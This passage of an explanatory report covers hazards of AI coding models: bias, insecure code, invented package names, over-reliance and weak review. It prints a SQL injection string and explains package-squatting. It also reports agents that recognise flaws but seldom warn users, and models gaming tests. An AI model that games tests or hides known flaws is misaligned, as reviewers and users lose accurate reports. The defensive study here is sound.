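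The probability rating of E ("improbable") depends entirely on the model's limitations, and Khlaaf and colleagues warn that the risk may grow as models advance. Current agents edit several files of a company's software in one task, so the premise that code models can do only narrow tasks no longer holds for ordinary programming. Suppose, as an illustration, that an assessor raised the probability to C ("occasional"). The rating before controls would be 1C, which means "stop". If the old controls still lowered the severity to 3, the result would be 3C, which calls for a senior decision. But an agent routinely writes helper functions and calls its model many times per task, so strict versions of either control would cripple the product. Without them, the rating would stay at 1C. The assumed rise in probability may be too large, because building a weapon also takes materials, hardware and testing,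 which a code model doesn't supply.

### Comparison with capability thresholds

AI companies now organise much of their safety policy around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that all the frontier companies have published such frameworks, but none describes in detail a structured way to identify and analyse hazards.

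A threshold deals better with the weakness in the weapons rating. The company decides in advance which ability would require more protection, so a change in the model's test results prompts action directly. Khlaaf and colleagues called for continuous evaluation of Codex, but under their method a rating changes only when someone reassesses the hazard. Their method is broader, though, because a company sets thresholds only for dangers it has already thought of, while a search through six areas also turns up less dramatic problems, such as misused software licences and misleading interfaces. A company can use both, with a hazard analysis to identify the dangers and thresholds to specify when to reconsider them.

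### What the analysis foresaw

The table lists the main hazards from the two OpenAI papers, with their state in late 2026.

| Hazard | Concern in 2021–22 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Users accept code that looks right but is wrong | More serious with agents, which can act before anyone checks |
| Misalignment | The model writes worse code than it could | Persists, including in new forms such as gaming tests |
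| Bias | Code contains stereotypes or discriminates | Still common in tests published in 2026 |
| Insecure code | The model suggests vulnerable code | Persists in newer models |
| Faster model-building | Surveillance and disinformation become cheaper | Agents now do machine-learning research |
| Unclear liability | It is uncertain who answers for misused licensed code | Only partly settled |
| Export control | US rules might cover use of the model | The US government has applied export controls to AI models themselves |
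| Job loss | Models replace some programming work | Employment studies disagree |

All eight concerns are still relevant, although a list that broad was unlikely to be entirely wrong. The ratings would be a better test of foresight, but Khlaaf and colleagues published only three of them, in a table they call illustrative. They also assume that a person reads suggestions and decides whether to use them. Their list, which they describe as incomplete, does not include an assistant that deletes files by mistake or follows instructions planted in a web page.

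### Bias in generated code

The third published rating, for biased code, was 2B before controls and 2C after. The original Codex paper had shown that, given only the opening line `def race(x):`, Codex often wrote functions that sorted people into a few mutually exclusive categories, in some cases just "white", "black" or "none". A company that built such a function into its software would apply those categories to everyone in its records.

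Newer models also write code that uses sensitive attributes. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, most of them openly available, to write programs for tasks such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending. The programs used a given sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, about 59% of the time when the request was for simple if-then rules, and about 88% of the time when it was for a machine-learning pipeline, which trains a predictive model on data. The models could leave out irrelevant information. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones, such as a person's favourite colour.

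Bui and colleagues treat this as a risk of discrimination, but did not measure whether the programs gave any group worse decisions. Leaving out race does not guarantee fairness, since a postcode can stand in for it, and a developer may need data on race to check for discrimination. Still, every program in the sample the team inspected by hand used the sensitive attributes as ordinary predictors, without any correction for fairness.

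Models appear to write less biased code when they reason, meaning that they write out intermediate steps before answering. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, tested nine small open models on hiring, college admission and medical treatment. They counted a program as biased if it scored people differently by a sensitive attribute, for example by adding a point for men. Reasoning cut the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%.

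Much of that improvement may come from worse code. Four of the nine models scored much lower on code quality when they reasoned, and their average bias rate fell from about 68% to 21%. In the other five, whose quality held steady or improved, it fell only from 61% to 56%. A broken or incomplete program contains fewer scoring rules of any kind, so the test may have counted some failures as fairness. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that the effort of reasoning about fairness reduces code quality.

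A model might also write worse code for some users than for others. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same programming problems with different descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a neutral prompt, adding a description lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.5 percentage points on average, but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by 3.4 to 5.7%. Security flaws did not vary consistently between groups. The evidence for this kind of bias is therefore much weaker than the evidence that models build sensitive attributes into the programs they write.

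## Security flaws in generated code

OpenAI listed insecure code among the hazards of Codex, and researchers have since measured it in many ways. Their results are easier to understand if one distinguishes whether a program runs, whether it does its task, and whether it resists attack. A program resists attack if it has no vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an attacker do what the software should prevent. A program can run and do its task for every honest user and still give an attacker access to the whole database.

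### One query, written twice

Suppose a company's website lets visitors look up an employee's phone number by surname. A model might write this line of Python, which sends a command to the staff database:

```python
db.execute("SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
```

The line pastes whatever the visitor typed into the command. For `Smith`, it returns Smith's number. But if the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the database receives this:

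```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the visitor gets everyone's number. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after the language of the command. Variants of it can read or delete other tables. The safe version is no longer:

```python
db.execute("SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
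```

Here the database receives the command and the surname separately and treats the surname only as data. The attacker's text now matches nobody.

A test that looks up Smith passes with both versions, but one that looks up O'Brien would fail with the unsafe version because the apostrophe ends the surname early and garbles the command. A tester who tried such a name would find the vulnerability by accident, but most vulnerabilities don't show up in ordinary use.

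### Why models write vulnerable code

Public code contains many queries like the unsafe one. Unless the model's developer filters the training data, an abandoned student project influences the model as much as a well-maintained project of the same length.

Most requests also don't mention security. A user may ask for a phone directory without asking for protection against injection attacks. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 24 small web applications in each of four programming frameworks. Adding one sentence telling the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities substantially raised the share of correct and secure programs for all three. The agents could evidently write more secure code than they did by default.

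Another cause is that developers judge code by tests, and most tests check only whether the code works. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, describes a case from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. Compiled code that copies an array must copy the data before it stores the array's length. If it stores the length first, the checks that should stop a program from writing outside the array can pass when they should fail. All the project's functional tests pass with either order.

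If developers also reward models for passing such tests during training, the models may get better at function without getting better at security. There is a little evidence of this in one study. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four models on programming tasks that all four had solved. On these tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which solved at least twice as many tasks overall. However, the older model solved at most 37 of the 186 tasks with any one agent, so the comparison is based on a few dozen programs.

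Models tend to imitate flaws in the code they are given, as Codex did, and agents read far more of a project than Codex did.

### Measured rates, from Copilot to current agents

The best-known early measurement is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), for which Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping at a point where a careless continuation would create a known type of flaw. They asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each and examined the resulting 1,689 programs with the CodeQL scanner and by hand. About 40% were vulnerable. Because the unfinished programs were designed to invite flaws, this figure does not measure how often Copilot's output as a whole is vulnerable. The researchers also did not test whether the programs did their task, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their comparison of benchmarks.

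Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, runs a similar test on current models. It gives them 80 tasks without mentioning security and scores the models alone, not agents. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that in July 2026 nearly all the code compiled, but the average security pass rate was 56%, almost the same as a year earlier. The rate was 63% for Python and 30% for Java. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, the rate was 15%, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

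The best scores had not risen either, so the average over more than 100 models was not hiding progress at the top. GPT-5.5 led in July with 68%, below the 72% that Veracode (2025) had given the older GPT-5 Mini the previous autumn. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 models were ahead by October and describes progress as slow.

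Veracode reports an overall average of 56%, but also averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones. An overall average cannot be higher than the averages of both its parts, so these figures must come from different sets of models.

Newer tests score function and security together, so a program that does nothing cannot pass as secure. *BaxBench* (2025) combined 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks to make 392 tasks, each asking for the server side of a web application. Even the leading models among the 11 tested rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

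SusVibes, a benchmark built by Zhao and colleagues, tests coding agents on large existing projects. The researchers looked for changes in which human programmers had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix and deleted the whole feature. The agent then had to write the feature from a description that did not mention the security risk. The project's own tests checked whether the feature worked, and the tests that came with the original fix checked whether it was secure. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. The 186 tasks cover 79 types of weakness.

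Endor Labs, another seller of code security tools and Haynes's employer, maintains a leaderboard based on SusVibes. The agents tested receive a general instruction to follow security best practices. The table gives one result from Zhao and colleagues, followed by those Haynes published in September 2026.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
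| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

The 2025 result comes from a slightly different set of tasks. The same combination scored 7.8% when Endor Labs ran it on its own version of the tasks (*AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, 2026), so the improvement since then is probably real.

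The last column is the most useful for deciding whether to accept code that passes its tests. Haynes sees a jump in that column from roughly 30% to 42% with the two newest models. But Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%, so Fable 5.1 leads it only because it writes more code that works. For both newest models, more than half of the working patches still contained the original flaw.

A model's score also depends on the agent software it runs in. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 scored 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor, a rival product.

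Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports similar results from a separate test, in which four recent models attempted 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83–95% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation, but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, which also sells application security, funded the study and says it had no influence on the design or conclusions.

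### How existing flaws spread

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues observed that a secure or vulnerable example in the prompt changed how secure Copilot's code was. Agents can encounter such examples on their own, because they search a project for similar code before writing new code. Sun and colleagues measured the effect by giving agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

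In one experiment, an agent wrote a new web application in a folder next to up to five finished applications, which it did not need for the task. Insecure finished applications cut the share of new programs that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with having no finished applications there. Secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. An application vulnerable to one type of attack mostly led to new code with the same type of flaw, and flaws that could not arise in the new task made little difference.

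In the other experiment, Sun and colleagues chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once fixed a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write outside the memory meant for it. They deleted the code at each place and asked the agent to write it again, once in a copy of the project where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary check and once in a copy where it did not. They tested the result by building the project and running an input known to trigger the original flaw.

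The effect was much larger here than in the web applications. Averaged over five agents, the share of safe results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The agents had to read the surrounding code to do these tasks, which may explain the difference.

The 35.4-point figure combines the harm done by bad examples with the help given by good ones, because the experiment had no neutral condition. Sun and colleagues also picked places in the code that had a close parallel elsewhere in the project, which made copying easier. They counted a program as functional if it compiled, so a few "safe" results may have come from programs that did too little to crash. The experiment is convincing evidence that agents copy flaws, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary work.

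Telling agents to follow a project's existing structure and style, a common instruction, makes the problem worse. When Sun and colleagues did this, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings widened to 39–55 points. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap, but in the web applications it also reduced the benefit of secure surroundings. The agents seem to have copied less of all the existing code instead of separating good examples from bad.

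Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases, so ignorance does not explain most of these flaws. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code in the project about 76% of the time. Yet they rarely volunteered a warning when they handed over their work. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

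The 70% may overstate what a review step would achieve, because Sun and colleagues asked the question only about flawed code. An agent that reported bugs in every program, sound or not, would score 100% as long as its reports included the right flaw in each flawed program. Judging a reviewer also requires knowing how often it wrongly flags sound code.

If each accepted flaw becomes an example for the next agent, a project's security could deteriorate with every contribution. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility but tested only a single step. Copying could also improve security, since a thorough repair gives later agents a better example.

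### Invented packages

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model predicts a package's name instead of looking it up. If a task calls for an obscure package, the model may join plausible words into a name that nobody has registered.

When a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, the programmer who tries to install it usually just gets an error message. But package registries let almost anyone publish under an unused name. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, register one and upload malicious software. The next programmer who follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code, which runs with that programmer's access to files and passwords.

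The attack works only if models repeat the package names they invent, and they do. Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by openly available models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. When the team repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

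Those models are now several generations old, so their rates should not be applied to current assistants. Agents have also changed the problem. An agent that tries to install a non-existent package gets an error and can choose another. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, and no error prompts the agent to reconsider. A company can close this gap by letting its agents install only packages from an approved list.

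### Is AI-written code less secure than human code?

Nearly all the benchmark figures above compare models with flawless code rather than with human programmers. On SusVibes, the original programmers score zero, because Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the programmers' version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. By that measure, an agent that scores 37% does better than they did.

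That comparison is unfair to the programmers because the benchmark includes only cases where they failed. It leaves out features that people wrote securely and that an agent might have got wrong. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue in *SecureVibeBench* that earlier benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison between humans and agents. Their own 105 tasks recreate the situations in which human developers introduced vulnerabilities. This makes the conditions more similar, but the tasks are still based on human mistakes.

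The best evidence that AI code is no less secure than human code comes from real projects. Kraishan, whose pull-request study also produced the figures on undone changes, searched 1.35 million added lines for eight kinds of suspicious pattern. Of the agents' pull requests, 2.9% contained at least one, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. Agents were less likely to leave passwords and other credentials in the code (0.9% against 2.2%), and no kind of pattern was significantly more common in their work.

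The agents also differed widely here. Cursor's rate was 1.6% and Claude Code's was 9.5%, about twice the human rate. But Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, and a longer change is more likely to contain a suspicious line. The per-line differences between each agent and the human programmers were negligible.

Unlike the benchmarks, this study has a proper human baseline, but its test of security is much weaker. It looks for suspicious patterns, which may not be real vulnerabilities, and no pattern would reveal a bug like the one in the Vyper compiler, where two lines were in the wrong order. The earlier caveat that agents may get easier jobs also applies. The data end in July 2025, before most of the models in the table above existed.

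The measured rate of flaws depends heavily on the scenario. Pearce and colleagues found flaws in about 40% of programs written in high-risk scenarios. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reports that a scan of 7,703 GitHub files with signs of AI authorship found a detectable weakness in 12.1%. Kraishan's figure for whole pull requests was 2.9%. Detection methods also differ, so the scenarios do not explain the entire drop from 40% to 3%, but the 40% figure does not represent the share of all AI-generated code that is vulnerable.

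Scanners and tests also miscount flaws. An early version of one of Kraishan's detectors mistook ordinary import statements for a file-access flaw, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. Running a real attack is more reliable because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists, though if one attack fails, another might still succeed.

Even the attack-based scores have needed correction. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, found that the leaderboard counted some solutions as secure although they failed the security test, and others as insecure although they passed. A bigger problem was that agents sometimes recovered the original programmers' fix instead of working out their own. One agent found a corrected copy of the software in its workspace and copied it character for character. In 137 of 182 confirmed cases, the model had apparently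 memorised the fix during training, and some of its code repeated long comments from the original word for word.

Endor Labs removes such cases from its scores. In the June corrections, this and the other changes lowered Claude Opus 4.8's result with Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5%. In the September round, Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, lists 38 confirmed cases for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for Astra. (Compagna gives Fable 5.1 a security score of 36.9%, where Haynes has 37.4%. With 179 scored tasks, the difference is a single task.)

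Removing memorised fixes makes sense for measuring how well a model reasons about unfamiliar code. It is less appropriate for measuring the security of the code users receive, because a remembered fix protects a program as well as an original one. The corrected scores may therefore be too low for work on popular public software, but they are the better guide for a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

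The strongest evidence on the other side is the last column of the SusVibes table. The September agents had instructions to write secure code, and most of their solutions worked, but more than half of those working solutions still contained a documented flaw. That is a high failure rate for security-critical code, however humans would have scored. It does not establish that AI code is less secure than human code in general, and Kraishan's comparison gives some reason to doubt that it is.

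### Do prompts and automated repair close the gap?

Security reminders help most on small, self-contained programs. A one-sentence reminder made the web applications that Sun and colleagues tested much more secure, probably because their likely flaws, such as SQL injection, have standard remedies. In the C and C++ projects, the reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 100% when the surrounding code was secure, but only to 68% when it was not.

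On SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, but the share of correct and secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had the agent choose the likely weaknesses from a list before it started, that share was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. Some programs became secure, while others that had been correct and secure stopped working. The agent picked about seven types of weakness per task, although the average task involved only one. These results are for Claude 4 Sonnet, and a current model might make better use of the same hints.

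Generated code can also be checked and repaired automatically after it is written. Surikov built a system in which one model writes a program, a second reviews it, and the first corrects it using the review and reference material on known attacks. Surikov tested the system with four Claude models on 26 requests for Python programs, chosen to cover nine types of weakness, and counted the warnings from two scanners before and after the corrections. The average number of warnings per program fell by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. When the model also received the scanners' original warnings, the reduction was 57%.

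The 42% result is more trustworthy than the 57% result, because in the 57% version the same scanners supplied the hints and graded the outcome. A model could therefore improve its score by rewriting whatever they flagged, whether or not the program became safer. Between 15% and 22% of repairs, depending on the model and version, also produced at least one type of warning that the original code had not.

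The models with the cleanest first drafts did not always have the best final results. Claude Opus 4.8 produced no warnings in 54% of its first drafts, compared with 47% for Sonnet 4.6. After repair using the scanners' warnings, Sonnet led by 75% to 70%. Surikov did not measure whether the repaired programs still worked, although Zhao and colleagues had found that attention to security can break working code. A repair system needs functional tests as well as scanners, because otherwise it may count a broken program as secure.

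## Over-reliance and the limits of human review

Security prompts and automated repair leave some flaws in generated code, and human reviewers are supposed to catch the rest. Over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output with less checking than its error rate warrants, weakens that safeguard.

### Over-reliance and justified trust

Trusting a tool that is usually right is often sensible. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of changes wrong and checking a change takes five minutes. If a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, as with a badly worded log message, skipping the check saves five minutes and adds an average of six seconds of repair time per change. If a mistake would stop a shop's payments and take 100 hours to fix, skipping the check adds an average of an hour. Skipping the check is over-reliance only in the second case, even though the assistant is equally reliable in both.

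Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice instead of checking independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by accepting a database query open to injection. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, for example by approving a change after a scanner found nothing.

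Programmers find it hard to match their trust to a model's real error rate because some failures, such as crashes, are obvious, while others, such as vulnerabilities, may stay hidden for years. If 2% of an agent's changes fail visibly and another 5% fail silently, its user sees a success rate of 98% when the true rate is 93%. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others deliberately skipped checks on low-stakes work, which can be reasonable.

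### The argument from human review

The usual case for the safety of AI-written code goes like this:

1. A qualified person reads the code before anyone uses it.
2. That person can spot the faults.
3. That person has the time to look for them.
4. That person has the power to reject the code.
5. So few faults get through.

The conclusion holds only if all four premises are true, and shortfalls in them multiply. If people read 70% of changes and spot 60% of the faults in those changes, they find only 42% of the faults. Under deadline pressure, they then let some of those through.

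### Who reads the code

The most detailed figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

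The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after, and approved about half without comment in both periods. Reviewers may read sound code carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures do not show exactly how much code went unread.

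Some companies deliberately remove human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Even the programmer who submits a change may not have read it. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more, with a response rate of 9%. Of those asked how reviewing had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 49% said programmers were more often unable to explain or justify their changes, and 26% said this happened less often.

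### Whether reviewers can spot the faults

Two experiments from 2022 tested whether people wrote less secure code with help from Codex models and reached different conclusions. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave an assistant to 33 people and had 14 others work without one. Most were students. The participants had up to two hours for short tasks, such as encrypting a message or adding a row to a database.

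On the encryption task, about half of the assisted group wrote insecure code, compared with 14% of the control group. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks analyzed, yet on average rated its answers as more secure on all five. Participants who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones.

The evidence for overconfidence is more consistent than the evidence for harm. The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points. The paper's text says 7% of that group wrote database code that was open to injection, but its table of results implies 21%. Across all five tasks, after adjustment for experience, the difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

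In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and half of the students had Codex suggestions. Three researchers then read all the code for flaws. The team concluded that the assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line was at most 10% above the control group's, a margin they had chosen as tolerable. In the assisted students' programs, 63% of the bugs were in code the students wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. These shares depend partly on how much code came from each source, so they do not show that suggestions were safer.

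The assisted students produced more code, and therefore more flaws. Their 204 functions that compiled contained 451 severe flaws, compared with 290 in the control group's 139. The assisted group's total was 56% higher, although the rate per function was almost the same (2.2 versus 2.1).

The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Perry and colleagues mostly chose tasks in which security was the main difficulty, and their one task in C also gave mixed results. Both experiments tested people who saw each suggestion before using it, so neither shows how well people supervise agents.

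Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled study in which 36 participants each did several Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect but still passed them. Participants readily noticed the failed checks but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. This is a serious weakness for security review, since most vulnerabilities don't make checks fail either.

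Agents may also make their users less able to review code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that students could finish tasks with an agent without understanding the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI became worse at reading and debugging code.

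Some evidence suggests that closer human involvement reduces vulnerabilities. In the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and "vibe-coded" changes, which users left largely to the agent, introduced detectable vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. However, users may choose to work more closely with the agent on different kinds of tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

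### More code, the same reviewers

At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of that increase reflects trends across the whole firm, and the main estimate for AI use itself is an increase by a factor of 1.46. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

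The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that in the two weeks after merging AI-authored work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

A revert rate counts only faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. It misses vulnerabilities that nobody has found, bugs that developers repair with a new change, and code that works but is hard to maintain. Less human review could lower the rate if people notice fewer faults.

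It also hides growth in the number of faults. If a company makes N changes, a share f of them contain a fault, and review catches a share c of those faults, then

**faults that escape = N × f × (1 − c)**

Suppose a company makes 100 code changes, two of them contain faults, and review catches half of the faults. One fault escapes. If the company makes 200 changes with the same fault rate and doubles its reviewing hours, review may still catch half, but two of the four faults escape. The rate of escaped faults stays at 1%, while the number doubles. To keep the number at one, review would have to catch 75% of the faults. If reviewing hours stay the same, each change gets half the attention, and the catch rate may fall. At a catch rate of 30%, 2.8 faults would escape on average.

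Software output has grown much less than coding activity, so the gains in useful software may not be large enough to justify more faults. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, projects worked on by 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use did not.

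Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights,

**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Doubling the amount of code while human effort stays fixed raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Review may not be the only bottleneck, since a team that publishes a new version every month will make 12 releases a year no matter how much code goes into each.

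In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. Thirty-five percent said that at least half of their reviews had been less thorough than they wanted.

### Power to reject

Reviewers usually have the formal power to reject a change, but using it can be difficult. One developer told Newman and colleagues that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described a target of merging three pull requests a week. When a company measures merged changes, as the one in He and colleagues' study did, each rejection makes it harder for someone to meet their target. The share of pull requests merged there still fell from 91% to 85%, so the target did not lead reviewers to accept everything automatically.

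Accountability can reduce over-reliance. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and co-authors in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question developers about selected work, without AI help, and halt that work if nobody responsible understands it. They know of no published scheme for leading AI developers that requires such understanding for work to continue.

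### Review by a second model

Models can read every change, and the best ones find many real bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to public projects, each containing a bug that humans later confirmed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five highest-ranked comments. An agent using Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

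The best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change, which suggests that machine review can add a great deal to human review. In the earlier example with 200 changes and four faults, human reviewers miss two. If a model caught 64% of those two, about 0.7 faults would escape, fewer than before the company doubled its output.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that people keep reviewing as well as they did before. At the company in He and colleagues' study, automated review partly replaced human reviewers. Yang and colleagues also found that performance fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

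False alarms are another problem. If each of 200 changes receives five comments, someone has to find the few that matter among 1,000. The benchmark cannot measure false alarms on sound code, because every change in it contained a bug. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that detailed instructions can lead models to flag non-existent errors in correct programs. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which machine reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews redirected the experts' attention, which can cause reviewers to miss problems the machine did not flag.

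A second model also helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose each of two models misses 30% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of faults get past both, but if they always miss the same faults, the figure stays at 30%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are likely to make the same mistakes because they share training data and design. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), the model DeepSeek-V3 was more likely to judge solutions correct when they were its own.

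Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the benefit of using different models as reviewers, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and Song discloses that some records of the same-model reviews cannot be verified.

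Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Song cites a study in which Kim and co-authors evaluated more than 350 language models. On one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Choosing a reviewer model from another company therefore does not guarantee that its errors will be independent.

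### What cybersecurity agencies advise

Government guidance still relies heavily on human review. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) covers software that people create by describing it in ordinary language. It makes the user responsible for directing the work and validating the results. It also recommends that organisations increase review, testing and approval as the risk rises, so a prototype without sensitive data needs less scrutiny than a login system.

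The guidance also warns about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, and recommends neutral questions. For example, "What could go wrong with this login code?" is better than "This login code is secure, isn't it?" The advice is not binding, though a court might give it some weight in a dispute over liability. The guidance also says that secure software still requires technical expertise, but vibe coding attracts people who have little. They can test whether a program does what they wanted, but often cannot judge whether it is safe.

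*AI Coding Assistants* (2024), a joint paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, is also non-binding. It recommends that developers check generated code and that companies expand their quality-assurance teams in line with any gain in programmers' productivity. Larger teams could keep the catch rate from falling, but two faults instead of one would still escape in the example of 200 changes.

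## Code models that act against the user's intent

Reviewers can catch a fault without knowing why the model made it, but the right fix depends on the cause. A model that cannot write a correct sorting routine needs more training or an easier task. If a model can write a correct routine but produces a faulty one anyway, making it more capable may not help and could make the problem worse.

### Misaligned or incompetent

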